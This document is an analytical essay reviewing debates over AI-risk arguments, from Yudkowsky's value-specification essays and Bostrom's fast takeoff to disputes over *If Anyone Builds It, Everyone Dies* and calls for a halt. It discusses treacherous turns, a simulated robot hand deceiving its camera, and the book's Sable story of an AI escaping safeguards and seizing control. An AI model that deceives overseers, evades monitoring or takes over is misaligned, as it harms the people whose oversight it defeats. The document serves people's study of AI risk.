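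Yudkowsky answered that someone else had invented those terms years after he wrote the essay, and that he didn't accept a clear division between them. He said it was therefore anachronistic to criticise the essay for its treatment of outer alignment. But a critic can use a later term for a problem the text discusses, and the essay is plainly about how hard it is to say what we want.

Another reader noticed that Barnett's original post mentioned the 2007 essay only in passing, mostly as background to what MIRI was saying in 2016 and 2017. Whether or not the parable is sound, the note doesn't answer his criticism of those later texts.

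Yudkowsky conceded that a perfect way of scoring outcomes "could possibly simplify some particular approaches to alignment", though he thought those approaches would still be too hard because nobody can get an AI to pursue a chosen target. This was close to agreeing with Barnett, who claimed that one part of the problem had become easier, but neither man treated it as agreement.

### Second thoughts

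About a year after his original post, Barnett wrote that he stood by its content but had been "too careless with my language". He thought he could have prevented some of the misreading with more effort, and that framing the post around MIRI's own terms had been a mistake.

Barnett then restated one of his main ideas, saying that around 2015 many people who thought about AI safety expected programmers to give an AI a specific goal, which it would follow rigidly to a disastrous extreme. Language models usually act on what their users mean instead. This version is easier to understand than the original argument, but it is a different claim. It concerns a wider group than MIRI, and it is about how AI behaves rather than whether we have a function for scoring outcomes. Barnett says openly that the two aren't identical, so nobody can fairly accuse him of quietly swapping one for the other.

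Some readers thought Barnett was right about the history. One reviewer wrote that "we" had changed our minds between about 2007 and 2023, using "we" partly to make this easier for others to admit. According to the reviewer, the community thought in 2007 that even approximate human values could not be safely extracted into a convenient form, and that a superintelligence could do it but would kill everyone. The reviewer said language models had since done it without killing anyone. The reviewer also found the early replies to Barnett defensive and suspected that people in middle age easily forget what they used to believe.

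Yudkowsky has published a list of 43 reasons to expect AI to be lethal, and Barnett's post dealt with part of one of them. Another commenter joked that the remaining reasons were enough to kill us about 42.5 times. Counting reasons doesn't show how much each one matters, but it is quite possible that the community learned something real from GPT-4 and that Yudkowsky still had little reason to become much less worried.

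A third reader objected to treating Yudkowsky as the final authority on his old essays, since someone who read them in 2024 may remember them better than someone who read them in 2008. Yudkowsky's memory is good evidence of what he privately believed, but weaker evidence of what he told his readers, who can check the essays themselves.

### Fragility of value and the 2025 book

Another of Yudkowsky's old arguments about human values is known as the fragility of value. It holds that a future shaped by an AI with most of our values can lose nearly all its worth if the AI lacks one that matters. For example, the AI might care about love and happiness but not about music or freedom.

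The philosopher William MacAskill complained in September 2025 that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* did not show the meaningful updates he had hoped for. Bensinger replied by quoting a private-channel comment in which Yudkowsky said that the book "does not go very hard on the old Fragility of Value thesis" because current technology is too poor to produce an AI whose values are nearly right. In his view, developers might get some of an AI's values roughly right in situations that resemble its training, but in other situations the outcomes it liked best would be very different from what they hoped for.

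The economist Robin Hanson understood the book in much the same way. In his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, he paraphrases its core argument as the claim that training an AI doesn't let us predict what it will want long afterwards. He repeats the comparison with evolution, from which no one would have predicted that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception.

Soares had already used contraception to make this point in 2017, so MIRI didn't invent the argument to replace one that GPT-4 had weakened. But the emphasis did change. The trouble in the broom story starts with the values Mickey forgot to write down, whereas the 2025 book argues that developers could know exactly what they wanted and still get an AI that wanted something else.

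Yudkowsky's comment doesn't concede Barnett's point. Barnett thought that specifying our values had become easier, whereas Yudkowsky thought that developers' methods had turned out to be so crude that a missing value was unlikely to be the problem. Both could be right. Yudkowsky gave a reason for the change in emphasis, and it made his outlook worse, so it hardly looks like a retreat to a claim that is easier to defend. It would have been better to give that reason in the book, where readers of the older essays could find it, than to leave Bensinger to relay a private remark.

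### Did MIRI move the goalposts?

Barnett doesn't quote anyone at MIRI saying that alignment would look easy once an AI could answer moral questions or follow instructions sensibly, or setting any other test for AI to pass. Bensinger argued that if MIRI had ever believed poor language skills were a big part of the problem, it should be easy to find a passage saying so. He also pointed to MIRI's first technical research agenda, from 2014, which explicitly said that poor language skills weren't the problem.

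The charge of moving the goalposts therefore fails, but Barnett's narrower complaint is sound. MIRI used the difficulty of specifying human values as a reason to expect alignment to be hard, and GPT-4 is evidence that at least part of that specification was easier than it had seemed. Yudkowsky insists that MIRI had always been talking about preferences, which is consistent with this evidence but leaves readers thinking they have no reason to change their views.

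It is harder to say how much more hopeful GPT-4 should have made Yudkowsky and Soares. One of MIRI's defenders imagined telling the Yudkowsky of 2008 that AI would master language years before superintelligence arrived, and was fairly sure he would not have said this solved a major part of the problem. That may be true, but nobody asked him at the time. If he or Soares had written down in 2017 how much of the difficulty they thought lay in specification, we could now make a rough estimate.

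## Whether the case needs a sudden jump in AI ability

Proponents used to describe AI going from unimpressive to unstoppable almost overnight. Yudkowsky now says his arguments don't depend on a jump that sudden, while some critics think they fail without it. Who is right depends on what the jump was supposed to prove.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defended at length the idea of a fast takeoff, a rapid rise in AI ability from below human level to far above it. He used it to support the claims that one AI system could overpower everyone else and that its makers would have no chance to learn by trial and error.

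### Why Bostrom expected a fast takeoff

Katja Grace summarised and criticised Bostrom's reasoning in *Superintelligence 6*, which she wrote for an online reading group. Bostrom asks how long AI will take to get from human level to far beyond it. He calls the takeoff slow if the answer is decades or centuries, moderate if it is months or years, and fast if it is minutes to days. His model is a simple ratio:

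rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to grow once AI reached human level, because success would attract interest and investment. Later, at a point he called crossover, the AI would supply most of that effort, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. Recalcitrance might fall at the same time, since the project could buy more hardware and the AI could quickly read the whole internet. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he didn't rule out a slow one.

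Grace thought the argument was weak because an AI project would probably use cheap hardware and the contents of the internet on its way to human level, so neither would be left to provide a sudden boost afterwards. She was right about the internet, since developers trained language models on vast amounts of online text long before those models could match people at most work.

She also asked how close crossover would be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working time on searches. They save 0.05 percent of their time, so their next improvement arrives hardly any sooner. The feedback becomes strong only when a project supplies most of what it needs for its own work. The example shows that Bostrom's conclusion depends on where crossover lies, and Grace complained that he gave no sense of the numbers. It doesn't refute him,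 because an AI that can do AI research comes much closer to supplying its own needs than a search engine does.

### What the speed was for

Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) explains why gaining one depends on how fast takeoff is. Leading projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of their rivals. If two laboratories are six months apart and takeoff lasts three days, the leader will have a superintelligence before the other's takeoff has started, but if takeoff lasts 30 years, the second laboratory will stay close behind throughout.

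The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano contributed a dissenting view to the same post. He argued that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate the world, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. One reader objected that the team could steal resources, or focus on defeating armies instead of outproducing economies. Another mentioned Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards, though others replied that disease and large numbers of local allies had helped them. Christiano agreed that very fast progress could well give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the rest of the world, but he doubted that progress would be so fast.

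Bostrom also relied on rapid AI improvement to explain why engineers couldn't correct their mistakes. He feared a "treacherous turn," in which an AI with unintended goals behaves well while people can still shut it down and turns on them once they can't. If AI improves slowly, people have years to catch weaker systems making clumsy attempts to deceive them, but they might never see a failed attempt if the takeoff lasts only days.

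### Arguments that did without it

By 2019, many people who worried about AI no longer used Bostrom's argument. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identified three features of that argument: it treats alignment as the source of the danger, assumes a sudden jump in ability, and concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely. In his view, the conclusion depended on the jump, and each of the newer arguments lacked at least one of the three features.

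Christiano and Grace kept the focus on alignment but dropped the assumption of a sudden jump. They argued that if people put misaligned AI systems to work throughout the economy, human values could gradually lose their influence over the future. They did not make clear whether this would count as an existential catastrophe. Other writers worried about risks other than misalignment, such as that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode what people value. None of these dangers requires a jump, but few of them threaten humanity's whole future, and the writers who raised them had described them in much less detail than Bostrom had his.

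Adamczewski reasonably asked people to say which argument motivated them, because the answer affects which research they should do and what a sceptic would need to refute. But he was describing a change across a field, and at least one leading advocate of the gradual argument had not retreated to it from the sudden one. Christiano had disagreed with Bostrom about takeoff as early as 2014.

A reader of the essay noticed that it overlooked another group, people who think a jump is unlikely, perhaps very unlikely, but still likely enough to prepare for. Their argument depends on a jump as much as Bostrom's did, and evidence that progress will probably be smooth wouldn't change their minds unless it made a jump much less likely than they already believed.

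Progress can be fast without being sudden. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* tried to distinguish progress that jumps from progress that is continuous but very quick, partly to assess the claim that the arguments had shifted. If some measure of AI ability doubled every month, it would never jump, but after a year it would be about 4,000 times higher. Someone who stops predicting a jump but still expects growth like that has changed their argument less than it appears.

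### Garfinkel's doubts

Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at the institute Bostrom directed, became interested in AI because he read *Superintelligence*. In the podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he explained why he no longer found the book's main argument convincing.

Garfinkel said the classic arguments assume a "brain in the box", a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI performs only narrow tasks and has little effect on the world for years. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a single system with roughly the abilities of a human mind. Bostrom wrote at length about how such a system might go on to become superintelligent, but Garfinkel could not remember any direct argument in the book that the human-like system would arrive so abruptly.

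He thought it more likely that AI would learn to do more tasks each year and that individual systems would slowly become more general. By the time one system could do everything a person can, AI would already have surpassed people at most things, and the world would be full of other capable systems. He also took seriously Drexler's suggestion that specialised systems would do most of the work, so that very general ones might never matter much.

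Gradual progress would weaken several steps in Bostrom's argument. People would see the danger coming and have time to set up institutions. Safety problems would appear in minor forms first, and engineers could test solutions on simple systems before having to rely on those solutions. They could also use AI tools to inspect other AI systems.

Garfinkel applied the same reasoning to the treacherous turn. He recalled a simulated robot hand that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it looked as if it was grasping the object. The trick was crude, and the hand's makers noticed it. He compared early AI systems to children, who lie a lot before they are any good at it. Even fairly skilful deception would be discovered if enough systems tried it. For example, if 50 systems each had an independent 90 percent chance of getting away with a lie, the chance that all 50 would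 succeed would be about half a percent.

He put the chance of a very large jump below 10 percent, though he called the number somewhat made up. He gave at least a one in three chance that economic and technological change would eventually become radically faster, but less than 5 percent that the shift to the faster pace would take only about two years. The best evidence he knew for a jump was human evolution. Our ancestors achieved little more than chimpanzees do, but after relatively few genetic changes, humans were going to the moon. He said a careful attempt to apply this comparison to AI might change his mind, but he had never seen anyone spend more than a page on it. Some people told him he was unfairly discounting arguments because nobody had written them up properly.

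Garfinkel's estimate of the chance of an existential accident with AI had fallen roughly tenfold, though he still thought the field should grow. He compared himself to a reader who finds a gap in a mathematical proof. The gap doesn't show that the theorem is false, and somebody may be able to fill it, but until then the theorem is unproven.

Garfinkel's case for optimism also has a gap, because the warning from small failures helps only if people understand the cause and are willing to stop. He said that people "presumably or hopefully" wouldn't continue with systems that kept failing in dangerous ways. By 2025, whether people would stop was one of the main things the two sides disagreed about.

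### Collier's review and Harms's checklist

In *More Was Possible*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier argues that Yudkowsky and Soares still rely on a fast takeoff but hardly defend one. Collier, who is herself worried about superintelligent AI, counts two sentences on fast takeoff in the book's introduction. She objects that AI progress, though fast, has followed fairly predictable trends. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would go from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but she thinks it has already spent plenty of time in between.

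Yudkowsky replied to an early version of the review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Collier disagreed, writing that without "some radical discontinuity" it is very hard to believe either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

Max Harms, who works at MIRI, answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Harms accepts that MIRI has talked about AI rapidly improving itself since its early days, and thinks this is fairly likely to happen, but says the book makes clear that the core argument doesn't need it. Harms goes through a summary of the book's claims by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford, and concludes that none of them requires an intelligence explosion. The table shows where Collier's objection still applies.

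| Claim in the book | Does it need a sudden jump? |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible and will eventually arrive | No |
| AI minds are alien, and nobody knows how to give them the right values | No, though developers might learn how if progress is slow |
| Training an AI to be nice won't work | No |
| Nearly any AI will want power | No |
| Humanity gets only one chance | Disputed |
| Extinction is nearly certain | Disputed |

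Harms is right about the first four. Taking 20 years to build a machine doesn't make its motives friendlier. The book's argument also doesn't require a single system to gain the decisive advantage Bostrom describes. Yudkowsky and Soares write, "It doesn't have to be just one AI that gets smart enough", and say they could have told a story with thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right moment to act together.

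The checklist is less convincing on the last claim. Harms defends the single chance at length but gives no separate argument that extinction would be nearly certain if progress were slow. Harms says that even then "the likeliest outcome is still catastrophe", which someone could accept while putting the risk at 60 percent. In a footnote, Harms admits to being more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

Collier had also changed her claim. The version of the review that Harms quotes called the intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". In her reply to Harms, she openly admitted that she had chosen the most extreme formulation and that it was inaccurate. She now made only a narrower claim, which is harder to answer, that the book's argument needs a radical break between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it.

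### Is Sable a sudden jump?

Part of the quarrel was about a story in the middle of the book. A company called Galvanic lets its new AI, Sable, think for 16 hours overnight. Sable works out how to get around its safeguards, escapes and eventually takes over the world. Harms says the authors chose an AI that can't improve itself much and doesn't become vastly superintelligent until humanity has lost control, to show that the danger doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

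Collier replied that Sable still wakes up overnight with a completely new ability and desire to escape. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that in the book, AI models had been thinking about how to avoid retraining as far back as 2024. Sable differs from those earlier models in that its plan would work, and any story in which gradual progress ends in a takeover must have a first AI whose plan would work. The same commenter corrected Collier's statement that Sable invents a way of reasoning without human language; Galvanic's engineers had built that in.

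Another commenter accepted the correction but thought a revised version of her point still held. Later in the night, Sable develops a new way of thinking that makes it more capable and that Galvanic's tools can't monitor. So the story includes a sudden failure of oversight, though no intelligence explosion.

Rob Bensinger defended the size of the step. He said the 16-hour run was based on o3, an OpenAI model that had recently done much better than its predecessors on a difficult reasoning test. He argued that the field regularly advances in steps like that, and that over a longer period they add up to a fairly smooth curve.

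Collier's better objection was to the language of the story. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the AI's abilities as "deep" and the methods of controlling it as "shallow tricks". If those descriptions are accurate, control will fail sooner or later, but using these words doesn't show that the descriptions are accurate. Her supporters and opponents could agree that the Sable story describes a possible future. That would be evidence that safeguards might fail, but Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on the claim that they will fail.

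### Two meanings of "only one shot"

Yudkowsky and Soares write, "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." Collier thinks this is true only if AI ability jumps suddenly. If AI improves gradually, she argues, developers can make mistakes with weak systems and use what they learn on stronger ones, so humanity gets more than one shot.

Harms instead counts only the attempt to build the first AI that could take over the world if its makers got its goals wrong, because if that attempt failed, nobody would survive to try again. Harms compares the situation to an asteroid detected too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. Experience with earlier spacecraft is useful, but if this mission fails, everyone dies. In the same way, failures with weaker AI are practice at a related and probably easier task.

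The comparison shows that people can have only one chance even if progress is slow, but not that they would fail. A space agency that had already deflected ten smaller asteroids would still have one shot at the big one, and it might be very likely to succeed. So when Collier says gradual progress gives us more than one shot, Harms can correct her wording, but Collier can still ask how likely our one shot would be to succeed after so much practice.

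Collier also thinks that Harms built too much into the definition. A misaligned superintelligence "capable of taking over the world" can do so by definition, but it doesn't follow that every misaligned superintelligence could. Biologists told her that the biological manufacturing often featured in MIRI's scenarios would require many real-world experiments, which take a long time however clever the experimenter is. Whether a takeover succeeds depends on the AI and on how people respond, with or without the help of other AIs. She expects a wide range of ability levels at which AI exceeds human experts but can't defeat humanity on its own.

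If that range exists and AI takes years to pass through it, the world could change a great deal before the dangerous moment. A review in Lawfare makes a similar point, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open what will happen before the first superhuman AI. It says they also leave open how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

### Why a slow rise might not help

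Bensinger gave the most direct argument that slower progress would make little difference. He imagines someone who says their general can never stage a coup because he gets only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but it eventually becomes strong enough to seize power. Tests done while the general is too weak to succeed don't reliably predict how he'll behave once he is strong enough. Even if you could read his mind and had trained him, while he was weak, to stop thinking about coups, the training would have to keep working under conditions where you had never been able to test it.

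Danger doesn't have to arrive with a jump in ability, because a small increase in ability can greatly change what an AI stands to gain by disobeying. Harms adds that an AI too weak to take over might not scheme, since scheming wouldn't get it anything, so the first dangerous AI might also be the first to try seriously. Harms isn't sure of this and doesn't base the case on it.

The analogy is less helpful as evidence that failure is nearly certain. Many countries have armies that could overthrow the government, and some have kept them loyal for generations, partly because generals have families, careers and much the same values as everyone else. Whether AI would have anything comparable is the alignment question again, so someone who expects developers to get an AI's values roughly right has no reason to accept Bensinger's conclusion.

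Bensinger and Harms also doubt that people would make good use of the extra time. Harms says developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs, none blatant enough to make most of them change course. Bensinger thinks companies patch each problem with little effort and carry on, and that competition leaves them less and less time to do anything better. Years earlier, a reader discussing Adamczewski's essay had imagined decades of worsening accidents, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems would help solve the problem. These are serious objections to Garfinkel's optimism about warnings, but they are also predictions about politics and business, where near-certainty is hard to justify in either direction.

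Bensinger sums up his view by comparing a gradual takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff and a sudden one to driving off a 2,000-foot cliff. Either fall would probably kill the driver. The comparison makes his conclusion clear but doesn't support it. Collier could reply that gradual progress is more like a steep hill, where a driver might crash but has time to brake.

### Irrelevant or insufficient

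Collier and Harms also disagree about what the book implies for current safety research. Collier says the book's argument depends on an unstated claim that existing AI is so different from a future superintelligence that studying current systems "can't teach us anything". Harms thinks Yudkowsky would say that today's work is relevant but insufficient, since people can learn a lot about a very hard problem without getting close to solving it. As evidence, Harms points out that the book is full of examples from current systems, and that Yudkowsky and Soares call the researchers who study the inner workings of AI "heroes".

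Harms is right that "irrelevant" is the wrong word for the authors' position, and Bensinger calls that description a common straw version of it. But Collier's mistake is understandable. Bensinger described how much progress on alignment he and a MIRI colleague expected from humans and weaker AI systems during a race to superintelligence: "basically none". That is a prediction about results, and someone could make it while believing that every experiment taught us something, though this may not reassure a researcher deciding whether to stay in the field.

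"Insufficient" also covers a wide range of possibilities. If safety research cut the chance of catastrophe from 95 percent to 90, nearly everyone would call it insufficient. If it cut the chance to 20 percent, many people would still call it insufficient, because a one in five chance of everyone dying is intolerable, but extinction would no longer be the likely outcome. The book's title is justified only if the research is almost certain to fail. MacAskill pressed Bensinger on how anyone could be so confident that no work done now would be enough.

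### A premise can be needed for one conclusion and not another

Collier eventually agreed with much of what Harms wanted to defend. She said she would accept a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*, but she objected to the claim that we definitely will. She thought MIRI's case was "maybe plausible" without a radical break, but she saw no argument that made it certain.

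An illustrative calculation shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a sudden jump, a 90 percent chance of catastrophe if it happens, and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't:

P(catastrophe) = (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.34

If we learn that there will be no jump, the chance of catastrophe drops from 34 percent to 10. That is still high enough to support the claim that the risk deserves serious attention. But someone who claimed that catastrophe had about a one in three chance has lost most of their argument, because that figure depended on the jump.

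The probability of a jump is also open to dispute. Bensinger points out that Christiano, the best-known advocate of gradual takeoff, put the chance of a sudden one at 30 percent in 2018. Christiano later said he might raise this to 50 percent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he lost. With a 50 percent chance of a jump, the total in the example rises from 34 to 50 percent.

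But the chance of catastrophe without a jump matters most to Collier and Harms. The next table changes only that figure, keeping the chance of a jump at 30 percent and the chance of catastrophe if a jump happens at 90 percent.

| Chance of catastrophe without a jump | Overall chance | Chance after ruling out a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 10% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the bottom row, a jump makes no difference. That is what Yudkowsky means when he says his arguments don't depend on one, and he is right if catastrophe is nearly certain either way. But then he has to defend the 90 percent for a world of gradual progress, and he can't use scenarios of sudden progress to support it. Even if a jump were sure to kill everyone, someone who gave it a 30 percent chance would need to put the risk without one at about 86 percent to reach 90 percent overall. Someone who accepted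 the top row's 10 percent risk without a jump would have to be about 89 percent sure of a jump to reach the same total.

Bensinger's cliff belongs in the bottom row. Collier's "maybe plausible" could fit either of the other two rows, and she would call even what the top row describes an unacceptable risk.

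## How strong a claim a call to halt AI requires

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence because they think it would almost certainly kill everyone, but a much smaller risk might also justify a halt. In September 2025, MacAskill, Bensinger and Buck Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, debated how much the claim of near-certain extinction matters.

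### What the book claims and what it asks for

Yudkowsky and Soares write that if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They don't claim to know when this will happen or what the AI will look like. In an online supplement, quoted in *The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025), they say their book's title doesn't express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend.

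Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban, which Kelsey Piper's review in The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, compares to the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments would stop research that might lead to superintelligence and gather powerful AI chips in places they could monitor. Nobody could own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Harms points out in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that eight such chips cost over $200,000, so the limit would hardly affect ordinary people. Companies could still offer tools such as ChatGPT.

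If governments won't go that far, Yudkowsky and Soares want them to at least prepare now so that they can stop later. They consider this insufficient but worth doing.

### MacAskill's objections

MacAskill wrote in his review that the arguments were worse than he had expected. He thought the book's comparison of AI training to evolution ignored important differences, since developers have tools that evolution lacked. He said that the frequent failure of today's AIs to do what people want is not much evidence that they would try to seize power. He added that even a misaligned AI might dislike risk and accept a deal with humans instead of attempting a takeover. He also thought Yudkowsky and Soares had skipped the most important period, between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could use vast amounts of AI labour to align the next generation of systems.

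He had three objections to the halt. It was extremely unlikely to happen, and it distracted from more practical technical and political measures. It could also backfire if governments did it badly, because stopping the leading companies would let others catch up, leaving more competitors if the race resumed. He suggested that if governments wanted to ban something, they could ban only certain kinds of AI, such as systems trained to carry out long tasks.

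In his reply to Bensinger, MacAskill described the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, giving 1 to 40 percent as an example. He had put it at 1 to 10 percent on a podcast. He favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, in which people pursue many measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI down once it starts speeding up its own development.

MacAskill worried that readers who saw a halt as the only hope would neglect easier gains, or would despair, as he thinks some people have over climate change. They might also accept a dangerous concentration of power in order to control AI. He recalled talking to someone who took the risk of takeover very seriously and had enough money to double philanthropic spending on AI safety. The conversation led to nothing because this person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which seemed hopeless. MacAskill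 guessed that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was largely responsible for that impression. This is only one case, and his explanation is a guess, but it shows how a bold demand could lose AI safety funding.

### How Bensinger misread the review

Bensinger argued at length against a position far more optimistic than MacAskill's. He described MacAskill as "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen", confident that researchers would solve alignment in time and that even the least careful companies would behave responsibly. In Bensinger's account, MacAskill also trusted whoever built superintelligence to use it wisely, and opposed government monitoring of computing power. Bensinger thought nobody could be more than 90 percent sure of all these predictions together, which left at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. If a plane had a one in ten chance of crashing, he wrote,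 you would stop your family from boarding it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Bensinger had put too much weight on one paragraph of MacAskill's review. In that paragraph, MacAskill quoted the book's proposal to make it illegal for AI companies to "charge ahead" as they have been doing, and then dismissed it. If his words are taken literally, MacAskill seemed to oppose any law that would restrain the companies. Habryka thought MacAskill was objecting only to a crude, immediate global ban, though Habryka also disliked how dismissive the review was.

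Shlegeris called Bensinger's description "a ridiculous straw man" and pointed to a line in MacAskill's review where MacAskill called the risk of a takeover "enormously important". Bensinger said he had hardly noticed the line, and that it could have been a polite way of describing a risk of one in 10,000. He still expected most readers to interpret the review as he had, but Shlegeris doubted they would.

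MacAskill confirmed that Bensinger had misunderstood him. He said that having the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable, and he denied opposing monitoring. He also admitted that he had worded the disputed passage poorly, and had some sympathy with the complaint that his review didn't sound alarmed enough. Bensinger had been partly right about MacAskill's view of the current pace of progress. MacAskill was unsure whether faster or slower would be better, but leaned slightly towards faster, partly because society would recognise the danger sooner. He wanted to slow down the later, more dangerous stage.

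Bensinger attacked a straw man, but he had said he might be wrong. He added an apology and a link to Habryka's correction at the top of his post, and later said he should have set out the positions MacAskill might hold and asked which one he held.

### Which claim a reviewer should answer

Bensinger now thought the two men agreed about most of what mattered. Both believed that AI companies were reckless, governments should get involved and monitor computing power, and the world might need to halt AI at some point. He thought these points mattered far more than whether the risk was 20 to 50 percent or higher.

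Shlegeris accepted that the weaker claims mattered most for decisions. But Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to build their book around a much stronger claim, that superintelligence built on current trends is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. Shlegeris and MacAskill thought the pair had failed to justify that claim, and Shlegeris considered it reasonable for a reviewer to answer the claim they had emphasised. In his own review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris had recommended the first two parts to the general public but said the book's thesis didn't persuade him. He suggested skipping the last part, which he thought was pretty bad.

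Bensinger agreed that reviewers could criticise the strong claim, but he wanted them to say much more about the points of agreement, particularly in a review that reached over 100,000 people on Twitter. Soares made a similar complaint in a tweet that Raemon reproduces. He found it weird for someone to say that their own technology has a 25 percent chance of killing everyone without adding that the world would be better off if everyone working on it, including them, were stopped.

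Shlegeris is right that reviewers may test a claim Yudkowsky and Soares put in their title. Bensinger's advice is still good for anyone writing for the public, because a reader who sees only the criticism may conclude that the critic isn't worried.

Bensinger wasn't using a motte-and-bailey. He never said that the book had meant only the weaker claims, and he had defended the strong one in his original reply. The weaker claims are good reasons to track chips and prepare for a possible halt, but the case that governments should halt now also requires an argument that less drastic measures would leave too much risk.

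### What "it" means

In the book's thesis, "it" is any superintelligence that someone builds with methods like today's. Harms's definition, which Collier thought assumed too much, is narrower: "a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world". This makes the title much easier to defend, because Harms's definition already includes two things that Yudkowsky and Soares have to prove. Leaving aside other ways a superintelligence might kill everyone, such as human misuse, their claim has two parts:

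P(everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence with today's methods) = P(it is misaligned and able to take over) × P(everyone dies if it is both)

Suppose the first probability on the right is 30 percent and the second is 95 percent. Then the title is 95 percent likely to be true on Harms's definition, while the book's thesis is about 29 percent likely. Most of the dispute over alignment is about the first probability, which Harms's definition leaves out.

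Even that definition does not quite make the title true, because an AI that had taken over might leave some people alive. Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, suggested in the comments on *The title is reasonable* that a takeover might have about a 30 percent chance of killing every human, though he expected it to kill most people on average.

Harms doesn't seem to rely on the switch. Harms used the narrower definition in an argument about whether humanity gets only one chance, not to answer doubts about whether today's methods produce misaligned AI. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a philosophy blogger, Harms states the thesis as the book does, as a claim about superintelligence built with modern methods. The accusation would be fair if Harms had told someone who expects alignment to succeed that "it" is misaligned by definition.

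Raemon offers another reading, in which "it" is an AI capable of defeating humanity and "current techniques" means growing AI through training that nobody properly understands. On this reading, many apparent objections don't contradict the thesis. Someone who expects our understanding of AI to improve dramatically isn't disputing what would happen without that improvement. Raemon says in a footnote that if people survived because they had learned useful things, their understanding would no longer count as close to today's.

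Greenblatt called this a motte-and-bailey. He said the motte was that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence directly, without understanding AI better than we do now. The bailey was that everyone will die on our current path unless there is a miracle or a long pause, perhaps of more than 15 years. He expects AIs to do huge amounts of research before anyone reaches superintelligence, and he asked whether "current understanding" would still be the right description after a million AIs had each spent 100 years on the problem.

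Raemon admitted that the wording had been "kinda motte-and-bailey-ish" and promised to edit the post. But Raemon also thought that the book set a high bar, and that a few more years of ordinary progress would still leave us with something like our current understanding. Another commenter, Vaniver, argued that saying the methods would change didn't help much, because the new ones might be worse. Greenblatt had claimed only that well-aligned AIs might find better ways to align their successors, not that new methods would be safer.

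Greenblatt identified two different claims, but Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't retreated from one to the other. Greenblatt thought they clearly intended the broad claim, and Raemon had narrowed it. The narrow claim gives less support to a halt because it doesn't cover a future in which researchers learn enough in time. Someone who wants a halt has to argue separately that researchers won't.

Harms fills part of this gap by finding three claims in the book: the title, the claim that humanity may plausibly build superintelligence with something like modern methods, and the recommendation to take dramatic action until better methods exist. A person can accept the title and still question whether the danger will arise. Piper would bet against anyone building the kind of superintelligence the book describes. She expects current projects to produce AIs that are superhuman in some ways but far from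 superhuman in every way. She still thinks nobody should be trying to build superintelligence.

### What a halt would add

Some people who support a halt are much less certain of extinction than Yudkowsky and Soares. Raemon wants a long global pause but thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is true. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, commented that a risk above 20 percent was easy to defend and high enough to support many of the book's conclusions. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were trying to defend a figure above 98 percent, which he considered unreasonable.

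The Argument explains Yudkowsky's impatience with people who want to study the danger further before acting. If a plane has a 50-50 chance of crashing, you ground it and then let the engineers run their tests. This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof of disaster first. But an airline knows that grounding the plane will work, and it can't make the repairs in the air, whereas MacAskill thinks people can make AI considerably safer without stopping its development.

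The benefit of a halt depends on how much risk would remain if governments and companies took every measure short of a halt. The figures in this table are invented.

| Risk if nobody acts | Risk with lesser measures | Risk with a halt | What the halt adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1% | 3 points |
| 10% | 9% | 1% | 8 points |
| 95% | 15% | 10% | 5 points |
| 95% | 90% | 10% | 80 points |

The top row is close to MacAskill's picture and the bottom row to MIRI's. The middle rows show that how much a halt adds beyond the alternatives doesn't depend only on the size of the risk. A halt adds more when the risk is 10 percent and the alternatives are useless than when the risk is 95 percent and the alternatives are very good. MacAskill acknowledged that someone could logically believe both that the risk was 10 percent and that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but he knew of nobody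 who did.

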